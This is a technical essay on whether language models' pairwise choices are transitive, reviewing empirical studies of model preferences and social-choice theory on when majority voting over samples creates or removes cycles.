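The inequality must hold for every choice of three options in every order. If it does, and there are at most five options in total, some mixture of orderings produces the choice probabilities, according to Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. Larger sets require further conditions, and Si notes that the number of conditions grows exponentially.

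Neither the triangle inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The second and third rows of this table are examples from Si.

| p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) | Weak transitivity | Left side of the triangle inequality | Large majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | Holds | 0.5, holds | Ranking ABC |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | Holds | 1.2, fails | Ranking ABC |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | Fails | 1, holds | Cycle |
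| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Fails | 1.7, fails | Cycle |

No mixture of rankings can produce the second row. If 90% of rankings place A above B and 90% place B above C, at least 80% must do both, and all of those place A above C. The third row is the first section's example of three equally likely rankings. Moderate transitivity rules out both of these mismatches when there are three options. It requires p(A,C) to be at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), so p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) is at most the larger of the two, which can't exceed 1.

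Psychologists have used mixtures to defend the consistency of human choices. According to *Transitivity of preferences*, a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that anyone has intransitive preferences, and data from many experiments designed to elicit intransitive choices are consistent with a mixture of transitive preferences. This may be a good defence of the person, or of the model's individual samples, but it doesn't defend a system that takes majority votes, since the third row fits such a mixture and still produces a cycle.

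Pure guessing also satisfies the triangle inequality, with a left side of 0.5. A higher temperature can therefore make a model's choices consistent with a mixture by making them more random. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, suggest this explanation for an apparent improvement in their results.

### When voting removes cycles and when it creates them

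A model with p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(A,C) = 0.7 is close to the Bradley–Terry example above. If a system draws one independent sample for each pair, its answers form a cycle in one direction with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108 and in the other with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112, so they are cyclic in 22% of runs. The next table shows results for larger votes, alongside the second and third rows of the previous table.

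| Samples per pair | Cyclic runs at 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | Cyclic runs at 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | Cyclic runs at 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 19% | 33% | 42% |
| 25 | 3.6% | 15% | 88% |
| 101 | 0.04% | 2% | 99.9% |

At 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, voting with 101 samples almost eliminates cycles. Each of the two closer votes goes the wrong way about 2% of the time, and the third almost never does. A cycle usually requires both closer votes to go wrong, which happens in about 0.04% of runs. The system returns the ranking ABC in about 96% of runs, and nearly all the rest return ABC with two adjacent options swapped.

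With the three equally likely rankings, taking a majority vote over more samples makes cycles more common, as the first section explained. When each comparison uses a single, freshly drawn ranking, this example produces cycles 33% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no mixture of orderings of three options can exceed that rate under the same sampling.

The rate of cycles in single samples doesn't indicate whether voting will help. It is about 33% both at 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and with the three equally likely rankings, but large votes lead to a ranking in the first case and a cycle in the second. Votes of three wouldn't reliably separate the two cases, since the rate at 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 hardly changes until the votes are larger. To tell whether voting will help, a developer has to estimate the choice probabilities for each pair. Song and colleagues found few violations of weak stochastic transitivity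 in ten Llama models in 2025, but many in their 2026 study of 20 models.

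## Whether a model's choices follow one ranking, several or none

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published experiments with gambles that can lead people to make circular choices. One set has five gambles, which range in small steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The chances of neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, so a person may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles is harder to ignore, so the same person may choose the better odds. Someone who chooses in both these ways prefers each gamble to the next one, but prefers the last gamble to the first.

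In a 2025 study, Song and colleagues gave three of Tversky's sets and two later ones to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They presented each pair in both orders and in six formats, such as fractions or percentages, and repeated each question with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first.

This gave 20 choices per pair for each combination of model, gamble set and format. Song and colleagues tested whether the choices in each combination fitted weak stochastic transitivity, and whether they fitted a mixture of orderings. They recorded a violation if a statistical model with no restrictions on the choice probabilities predicted the data more than about three times as well as the restricted one. Across 600 tests they found 11 violations, ten of the mixture of orderings and one of weak stochastic transitivity.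 All 11 came from models that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions, and seven of them came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

With five options, only about 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak transitivity, and 5% fit a mixture, so few arbitrary choice patterns would pass these tests. But a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would pass both, because Song and colleagues combined the two orders, and the model would appear to choose each option exactly half the time. The untuned models' lack of violations may therefore be partly due to habits like this. The models are also old, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024.

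### A test for one noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues tested seven more recent models with downloadable weights and 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items two at a time in each of four tasks. Two tasks were factual, asking which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The others asked which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, a dilemma from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

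Researchers usually treat inconsistent choices as noise around one ranking. If that noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, the choice probabilities must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (see the previous section). Chawla and colleagues tested this condition without assuming a particular noise distribution.

1. They gave each item a Borda score, which is the average share of comparisons it won against the other 49.
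2. They found the rising curve that best predicted the choice probability for a pair from the gap between the two scores. The curve served as their null model, the account to be rejected if the data didn't fit.
3. For every three items A, B and C in order of score, they calculated how far p(A,C) fell short of the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), counting zero if it didn't. The average over all triples is the deficit.
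4. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve, with as many comparisons as in the real data, and compared the simulated deficits with the real one.

The simulations are needed because sampling error would produce some shortfalls even if strong transitivity held. In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed shortfalls were larger than sampling error would explain. This was also true when the wording and order were fixed, so differences between prompts can't fully explain them.

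The median excess across the eight prompt conditions ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. With so many comparisons, even a tiny excess can be statistically significant. The second step is also an approximation, because it uses gaps between Borda scores in place of gaps between utilities. Chawla and colleagues justify this for utilities that lie close together, so it may work less well for a list of cities that includes New York, which is much larger than most.

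### Violations without cycles

This result is weak evidence about majority votes, because strong transitivity can fail even when the majorities are coherent. In the previous section's example, p(A,B) and p(B,C) are 0.9 and p(A,C) is 0.6. The shortfall is 0.3, more than three times the largest median excess in the study, yet votes over many samples return the ranking ABC. A model could violate strong transitivity on every triple and never produce a majority cycle.

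Voting fails if the majority choices among three options form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues show such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B. When asked whom to sacrifice, the model usually picks a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

The paper doesn't count such cycles among the 19,600 triples that 50 items contain. One appendix introduces results for weak transitivity, but its table includes only the strong deficit and a measure of how far the choices depart from the Bradley–Terry rule for multiplying odds. The figures for strong transitivity are also hard to interpret, because the main text gives a violation rate of 5.7% for DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations and an appendix gives 42%. The study therefore shows that majority cycles exist in at least one model, but not how common they are.

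### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that each model contains several rankings. They fitted a mixture Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer comes from a three-step process. The language model draws one of up to five sets of utilities at random. With some probability it then ignores them and tosses a coin. Otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. The choice probability is

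p(A,B) = Σ w_k · [ c_k/2 + (1 − c_k) / (1 + exp(u_k(B) − u_k(A))) ],

where w_k is the weight of the k-th set of utilities, u_k(A) is the utility it gives to A, and c_k is its chance of a coin toss. The fitting method favours a small number of sets unless the data call for more.

Since some sets have little weight, the paper reports an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ w_k ln w_k). This is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. Human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. The first ranking favors children and pregnant women, and the second favors doctors and executives.

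| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An asterisk marks a fit that failed the paper's checks for convergence. The effective number is close to one in nine of the 28 fits. Only GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen 2.5 14B have several rankings in every task.

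A model's choices can follow several rankings without reflecting several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two rankings that together carry 41% of the weight, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this kind of persistent error about particular items "structured confusion".

The effective number of rankings doesn't track the violations it is meant to explain. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has one ranking and a median excess deficit of 0.077, while DeepSeek-R1 14B has about four rankings and an excess of 0.021. One Bradley–Terry ranking with coin tosses always satisfies strong transitivity, so OLMo's violations must have some cause other than a mixture of these rankings.

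The fit uses only the number of wins in each pair, so it can't show whether a sample that puts A above B would also put B above C. In simulations with known rankings, the method recovered them well in most conditions. It did worse when there were five rankings or when coin tosses dominated, and several estimates in the table are close to the maximum of five.

### Predicting comparisons the fit hasn't seen

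A model with five sets of utilities will nearly always fit past choices better than a model with one. To test whether the extra sets capture something real, Chawla and colleagues hid all comparisons for one fifth of the pairs, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted the hidden choice probabilities. They repeated this until every pair had been hidden once, then compared the models' average squared errors.

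The mixture matched or beat the single-ranking models in most cases, so its advantage isn't just overfitting. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this difference to the mixture fitting nearly one ranking on jokes and city populations, but their own estimates don't support that. Five of the seven models have an effective number of rankings of at least 1.6 on jokes, and four have more than 2 on city populations. If those additional rankings were real, they should have improved prediction more.

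The test compares the mixture only with Bradley–Terry models that have one set of utilities. It shows that one such ranking is often too simple, but a different kind of model might predict the hidden pairs as well as the mixture does.

### Correlated noise and several criteria

One alternative is a single ranking with correlated noise. In the previous section's snack example, such noise broke strong transitivity but left the majorities in order. Something similar could happen if a model's answers about executives and doctors both depended on how much weight it gave social status in that sample. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from a mixture.

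The model may instead judge options by several criteria. For example, it might score three options from 1 to 3 on each of three criteria and, when comparing two options, pick the one that scores higher on more criteria.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose answer A beats B on the first and third of three criteria, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. If a model prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria, its preferences form a cycle even without randomness. This is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters, and it occurs within each sample rather than between samples. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a type of preference model that can represent such cycles because it gives each pair of answers a score that needn't be the difference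 between their utilities.

Some choice probabilities would favour this explanation over a mixture of orderings. A model that follows the cycle in 90% of its answers can't be a mixture, because it violates the triangle inequality, but a model that follows it in only two-thirds of them could be. Chawla and colleagues don't report testing the inequality directly.

### One utility function per model

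Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They collected 20 answers for each pair tested, ten in each order. The models varied widely in size but are now old, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

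To each model's choices they fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which the amount of noise can differ between outcomes. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and noise variance σ²(x), then

p(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the 1,000 means and variances from 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, mostly ones in which the utilities seemed close. They then tested how often the outcome with the higher mean was the one the model had chosen more often in randomly selected pairs held out from the fit.

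The fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's choice in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Across models, accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability, with a correlation of about 0.76. The probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues describe this as the rate of cycles in sampled preferences. Suppose each triple is tested with one independent answer per pair. If the majority answers for the three pairs form a cycle, the sampled answers will also form a cycle at least a quarter of the time, so a sampled rate of 1% means that at most 4% of triples have cyclic majorities. A system that answers occasional questions would seldom encounter a cycle. But 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million triples, so even a cycle rate of 0.1% would leave more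 than 20,000 cycles.

Some of the apparent coherence may come from easy questions. The list includes both a ceramic coffee mug and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, so random pairs from it will often have an obvious answer. Where the choice isn't obvious, 20 answers per pair leave much doubt. If the votes were equally one-sided in all three pairs, Toyoda's test, which accepts transitivity only if the data rule out a violation, would require at least 15 to 5 in each.

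Averaging over the two orders also matters, because some choices depend on position. GPT-4o always picked option A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. When the sum was $10,000 or $1,000, it picked the same item in either order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always choosing the same letter expresses indifference, and that averaging correctly converts it into a tie. Counting these cases as ties improved the fit for many models. It is less clear that a forced choice reveals a preference at all, because in an experiment cited by Graham and colleagues, GPT-4o always took a neutral option when it had one.

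### Replies and replications

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted separate utilities for religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and never less than 88.9%. The choices also passed checks for transitivity. The original finding therefore doesn't depend on the 2025 models or on one long list of unrelated outcomes. However, fitting each subject separately doesn't test whether one ranking covers all four subjects.

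Zhou and Ackerman question what the utilities mean. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better work, since work written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. A coherent set of choices is thus weak evidence that a model will act on the ranking elsewhere. This matters less for a system that only collects votes on stated choices.

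*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) traces the main failures of coherence to how researchers ask the question. The models it tested were largely coherent about the economic content of investments, but they also responded to irrelevant features of the prompt.

The findings of Chawla and colleagues are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, although Chawla and colleagues present theirs as evidence against the single-utility account. Their test rejects a single utility function with the same noise for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between items. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 0.2, 0 and −0.1, and their noise has standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The Thurstonian formula then gives p(A,B) = 0.92, p(B,C) = 0.54 and p(A,C) = 0.62. These probabilities all come from one utility function, yet they violate strong transitivity,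 which requires p(A,C) to be at least 0.92.

High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't rule out a mixture of rankings. If a model follows the ranking ABC in 60% of samples and CBA in the other 40%, one utility function predicts the more common choice in every pair.

### What each account predicts about voting

The accounts differ in what would happen if a developer replaced single answers with large majority votes on each pair.

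| Why samples differ | Result of large pairwise votes |
|---|---|
| One ranking with normally distributed noise, even if uneven or correlated | A ranking |
| Several fixed rankings, one with more than half the weight | That ranking |
| Several fixed rankings, none with more than half the weight | A ranking or a cycle |
| Circular preferences from several criteria, with some noise | A cycle |

If Mazeika and colleagues are right, voting should remove most cycles, and do so more reliably in more capable models. Their Thurstonian model can't produce a majority cycle, because p(x,y) is above one half exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y).

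Under the mixture account, the predicted result of a large vote depends on the fit. In 12 of the 28 fits, the effective number of rankings is clearly below two, which implies that one ranking has more than half the weight. If the rankings had no noise of their own, large votes would follow that ranking. In the other fits, the result depends on which rankings the model mixes and in what proportions. Noise within the rankings can change the result in either case, because a ranking with less weight but more consistent choices can outvote a dominant ranking with noisier ones.

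Testing the choice probabilities directly can separate these cases better than comparing fitted models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined moral choices by five models and found that 36 of 60 choice sets fitted one majority ranking, but only 13 fitted a mixture of orderings.

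## How likely cycles are and what rules them out

When a model mixes several rankings and none has more than half the weight, pairwise votes over many samples may produce either a ranking or a cycle. By McGarvey's theorem (1953), any pattern of pairwise majorities, including a cycle, can come from some set of consistent rankings.

The proof uses two rankings for each pair of options, as Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan explain in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026). Suppose A should beat B. One ranking starts with A and B, then lists the other options in some order. The other ranking lists those options in reverse order and ends with A and B. Both place A above B, but they put every other pair in opposite orders, so those votes cancel. Repeating this for every pair produces the whole pattern. For three options in a cycle, it gives two copies each of ABC, BCA and CAB, the rankings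 in the first section's example.

With n options, this method uses n(n − 1) rankings, and each majority is only 1/2 + 1/(n(n − 1)). For 50 options that is 50.04%, and the previous sample-size formula gives about 30 million samples per pair. But cycles can have larger majorities. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) cites a proof that n + 2 rankings are enough, so 50 options need at most 52 rankings and every majority can be about 51% or more.

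A cycle among three options needs only three rankings. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan report that three equally weighted rankings can produce every pattern of majority preferences on up to seven options, and five can do so on up to twelve. Some patterns on 22 options require more than five rankings. Because so few rankings can produce a cycle, we have to assume something about which rankings occur, or how often, to exclude cycles.

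### Options on a line

The best-known assumption is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. It holds when the options can be placed on a line so that each sample has a top option and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Equivalently, no sample ranks an option below both an option to its left and an option to its right.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a persistent cough, and the candidate answers differ only in caution.

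| Answer | Share of samples that rank it first |
|---|---|
| A: wait another week | 40% |
| B: ask a pharmacist | 15% |
| C: see a doctor this week | 20% |
| D: go to hospital today | 25% |

Plurality voting selects A. In pairwise votes, B beats A by 60 to 40, because every sample that ranks B, C or D first ranks B above A. B also beats C and D with at least 55% of the vote, because every sample that ranks A or B first ranks B above C and D. B is the Condorcet winner, even though the fewest samples rank it first.

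B wins because it is the favourite of the median sample, the one in the middle when the samples are ordered by their favourites. When B is compared with an option on one side of it, the median sample and all the samples on the other side prefer B, and they make up more than half of the samples. If the order of the options is known, a system can therefore find the Condorcet winner by asking each sample only for its favourite and taking the median instead of the most common answer.

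The rest of the majority relation is also free of cycles if the number of samples is odd. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, where B is the middle option. More than half of the samples prefer C to A and more than half prefer A to B, so at least one sample ranks C first, A second, and B last. Single-peakedness rules out ranking the middle option last. The same argument excludes a cycle in the other direction.

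The resulting ranking may not match any sample's ranking. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of such conditions, gives the example of the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CBAD, whose majority ranking is BCAD. The survey also notes that the condition is demanding. Only 2^(m−1) rankings of m options are single-peaked on a given line. For five options, that is 16 of the 120 possible rankings.

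### Samples on a line

Cycles are also impossible if the samples, rather than the options, can be placed on a line so that, for every pair of options, the preferred option changes at most once along the line. Such preferences are called single-crossing.

This happens if samples differ only in how much weight they give to one consideration, such as caution. Let the value of answer x be q(x) + t · c(x), where q(x) is its quality apart from caution, c(x) is its level of caution, and t is the weight, which varies between samples. The difference in value between two answers is then linear in t, so it changes sign at most once. The next table applies this to a borderline request, with values of 0 for a plain answer, t − 4 for an answer with a warning, and 2t − 5 for a refusal.

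| Weight on caution, t | A: plain answer | B: answer with a warning | C: refusal | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −5 | ABC |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | CAB |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | CBA |

These rankings aren't single-peaked on any line, because each option comes last in one of them, and single-peaked rankings never put the middle option last. The majority ranking is still CAB, which is the middle sample's ranking.

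With any odd number of single-crossing samples, majority voting on every pair gives the middle sample's ranking. If the middle sample ranks A above B, then all the samples on at least one side of it must do the same, since otherwise the order of A and B would change twice. Together with the middle sample, they form a majority. A system could therefore return the middle sample's ranking without voting on every pair.

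### Sen's value restriction

In 1966, the economist Amartya Sen proposed value restriction, a weaker condition that includes both of these cases. It requires that among any three options, there is one that no sample ranks first, one that no sample ranks second, or one that no sample ranks last. With single-peaked samples, for instance, the middle option never comes last.

Near-duplicate options can also rule out cycles. Suppose B and C are two versions of the same proposal and A is a different one. Each sample ranks A either first or last, so the possible rankings are ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA. With an odd number of samples, majority voting cannot produce a cycle, whatever the share of each ranking.

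The proof again uses the fact that any two majorities share at least one sample. If A beats B and B beats C, some sample must have the ranking ABC. If C also beats A, some sample must have BCA and another CAB. Each option is then first, second and last in at least one sample, so value restriction fails.

No weaker condition on which rankings may appear would rule out cycles. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* shows that if a set of rankings violates value restriction, an odd number of votes drawn from that set can produce a cycle. But a violation doesn't make a cycle likely. If 90% of samples follow ABC and 5% each follow BCA and CAB, value restriction fails, but the majorities still form the ranking ABC.

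### When only most samples fit

The softmax formula gives every token a nonzero probability, so a model that samples from all of them will occasionally produce any given ranking. These conditions can therefore hold only approximately, and their usefulness depends on how much harm the exceptions do.

If the exceptions are spread evenly over all possible rankings, they don't cause cycles in large votes. They split equally on every pair, so they shrink each majority without reversing it. Cycles become a risk when the exceptions tend to favor the same rankings.

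A small share of exceptions can produce only weak cycles. Suppose B lies between A and C, and a share e of the samples are exceptions that rank B last. If the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, then at least p(C,A) + p(A,B) − 1 of the samples rank C first, A second and B last. This share can't exceed e, so at least one of those two majorities is no larger than (1 + e)/2. With 10% exceptions, any cycle includes a majority of 55% or less.

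No published study seems to have measured how close the rankings sampled from a language model come to being single-peaked. If each answer follows some ranking, the cycle that Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B's moral choices rules out single-peakedness for those three options. A proper test needs full rankings, but most other data on model preferences consist of separate pairwise answers. The test is easy to run, since *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* describes an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of rankings times the number of options.

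The evidence from human preferences is discouraging. The survey cites a study of real elections in which even a looser condition, with two lines instead of one, fitted only 47% to 65% of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that deliberation brings people's preferences closer to a single line, a possibility that also matters for debate between models.

### Two or more criteria

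The guarantee no longer holds when samples can vary independently on two criteria. Suppose three answers differ in caution and detail, each scored from 0 to 10. Answer A scores 0 on both, B scores 10 for caution and 0 for detail, and C scores 5 for caution and 9 for detail. Each sample has its own ideal combination of scores and ranks answers higher the closer they are to it.

| Sample's ideal (caution, detail) | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
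|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 7.0 | 9.2 | ABC |
| (9, 3) | 9.5 | 3.2 | 7.2 | BCA |
| (3, 6) | 6.7 | 9.2 | 3.6 | CAB |

On either criterion alone, preferences based on distance would be single-peaked. Together, they produce Condorcet's cycle.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when every point in such a space is an available option and none is a Condorcet winner, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. Usually there is no Condorcet winner in such a space. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to preferences that don't depend on distance, provided that they vary smoothly. A system that revises an answer step by step, keeping each revision that a majority of its samples prefers, could therefore move from a good answer to one that every sample considers worse. Whoever chose the order of the revisions could choose the final answer.

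The theorem matters less for a system that compares a few fixed candidates, because most of the points needed for such a chain aren't available. It also doesn't apply when the ideal points are spread symmetrically around a centre, as in a bell-shaped distribution. A sample prefers A to B if its ideal point is on A's side of the line halfway between them. Any line through the centre divides the samples equally, so if the halfway line misses the centre, the side containing the centre has more than half of them. The option closer to the centre therefore wins every large vote, and distance from the centre ranks all the options. Additional criteria make cycles possible, but whether cycles occur depends on how the samples are distributed.

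### Cycles among random rankings

The classical way to estimate how often cycles occur is to assume that each voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. Three voters can rank three options in 6³ = 216 ways. A cycle occurs only if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC, in any order. This happens in 12 of the 216 cases, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18, or about 5.6%.

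With more voters, the probability rises to about 8.8%. The three margins (A over B, B over C, and C over A) then approximately follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between any two is −1/3. It is negative because a ranking that places A above B and B above C can't also place C above A. The chance that all three margins have the same sign is

1/4 − (3/(2π)) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877.

Cycles become more common as the number of options grows. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, the share of elections without a Condorcet winner rose as follows.

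| Number of options | Elections without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

### Why these figures don't carry over

The classical figures, which give ten options no clear winner about half the time, rest on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Every pairwise choice probability is then exactly one half, so the figures apply to a model that is indifferent between all the options and whose cycles come entirely from chance. They don't show that a system choosing among ten options will lack a clear winner that often.

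Samples from one prompt are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which will rarely be exactly uniform. As the number of samples grows, the outcome depends less on chance and more on that distribution. The next table compares three distributions that are hard to tell apart in small samples. Each sample is a full ranking of three options.

| Probabilities of the rankings | Cycles with 3 samples | Cycles with 10,000 samples |
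|---|---|---|
| All six equally likely | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| ABC 20%, the other five 16% each | 5.5% | Less than 0.01% |
| ABC, BCA and CAB 20% each, the other three 13.3% each | 6.2% | Nearly 100% |

In the second row, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with 52% of the vote. In the third row, the majorities form a cycle, each with 53.3%. Both distributions are fairly close to uniform, but with many votes the second almost never produces a cycle and the third almost always does. With that many votes, whether a cycle appears is uncertain only when some pair is tied or nearly tied.

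For large votes, it is more useful to ask what share of distributions are cyclic. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, found by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide probability among the six rankings produce a cycle. This figure doesn't predict how often cycles occur in language models either, because nothing suggests that training picks a distribution at random from all those possible.

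### Models with one central order

Two common models of random rankings are more structured, and in both of them large votes produce no cycles.

The Mallows model has one central ranking, and other rankings are less likely the more they differ from it. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs on which it disagrees with the central ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the central ranking places A above B. Swapping A and B in any ranking that places B above A gives a ranking that is closer to the central one and therefore more likely. Each ranking that favours B is thus paired with a more likely one that favours A, so p(A,B), the probability of choosing A over B, is greater than one half. Majority votes over many samples therefore recover the central ranking. With three options and φ = 0.5, the probability of choosing the higher of two adjacent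 options is 0.67, and the probability of choosing the top option over the bottom one is 0.76.

In the Luce model, each option has a positive weight. A sample is a ranking made by drawing options one at a time without replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight among those remaining. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking ABC has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that A ranks above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights (the Bradley–Terry formula), which is 0.6 here. In any pair, the option with the larger weight is more likely to rank higher, so majority votes over many samples rank the options by weight.

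A mixture of such models can still produce a cycle. Suppose a system pools samples from three prompts, and each prompt gives Mallows rankings with φ = 0.5 but a different centre: ABC, BCA or CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 52.4% of the pooled samples. Without noise, each majority would be 66.7%, so the noise makes the cycle harder to detect in a small vote but doesn't remove it.

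### Smoothed analysis

*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) studies such cases in general using smoothed analysis. This method combines random and worst-case analysis, because uniformly random rankings are unrealistic and the worst case may be too pessimistic. An adversary chooses each voter's true preferences to make a cycle as likely as possible, and independent random noise then changes the votes.

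Xia proved that, for a fixed number of options and under mild assumptions about the noise, the highest probability of a cycle that the adversary can achieve either shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows or doesn't approach zero.

Repeated samples from one prompt all come from the same distribution, so Xia's adversary has nothing to choose. A developer who pools samples from several prompts or models is closer to that adversary, because the choice of what to pool can create a cycle that none of the sources has on its own.

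*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) assumes that all voters have the same kind of noise around different central rankings, and proves that Arrow's impossibility then disappears with high probability. Pairwise majority voting can still produce a cycle under this assumption, as it does in the three-prompt example.

### Correlated samples

Agreement between samples reduces the risk of cycles, even if no single ranking has more than half the weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that small systematic departures from all rankings being equally likely can make cycles much rarer.

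A vote can't correct a mistake that most samples share. As more samples agree on a ranking, a vote reproduces that ranking more reliably, so the result is more likely to be coherent but less likely to improve on the samples.

Samples can also depend on one another directly, for instance by copying earlier answers. Suppose each of 25 samples repeats one of three independent drafts, and each draft is right with probability 0.6. If each draft is repeated about equally often, the majority is right about 65% of the time, the same as with three independent samples. With 25 independent samples, it would be right about 85% of the time. If all 25 samples copy one ranking, the system never produces a cycle but is no more accurate than a single sample.

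### Many options, few rankings

Liu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion by keeping the number of rankings fixed while the number of options grows. Their paper is about people who rank a model's responses, but the mathematics also applies to samples that rank candidate answers. With at least three rankings and n options, they prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n),

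where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This holds for uniform rankings and for the Luce model, provided that the weights stay between two fixed positive limits.

For three uniformly random rankings, the result follows from dividing the options into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that no group contains one is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. With 50 options there are 16 complete groups, and the chance that at least one contains a cycle is about 60%. With 300 options it is 99.7%. The true probability of a cycle is higher, because this calculation covers only a small fraction of the possible groups of three.

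The Luce model can produce cycles when there are few rankings, even though large votes under it produce none. If the weights all differ, its choice probabilities form a ranking, and enough samples will recover that ranking for any fixed list of options. The cycles that Liu and colleagues describe are then a form of sampling error, which becomes almost unavoidable when a few rankings are used to decide a very large number of pairs. Hiring people to rank responses is expensive, so their number may well stay small. A developer who samples a model can draw more rankings, although the number needed rises as the options become more closely matched.

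### A cycle somewhere and a cycle at the top

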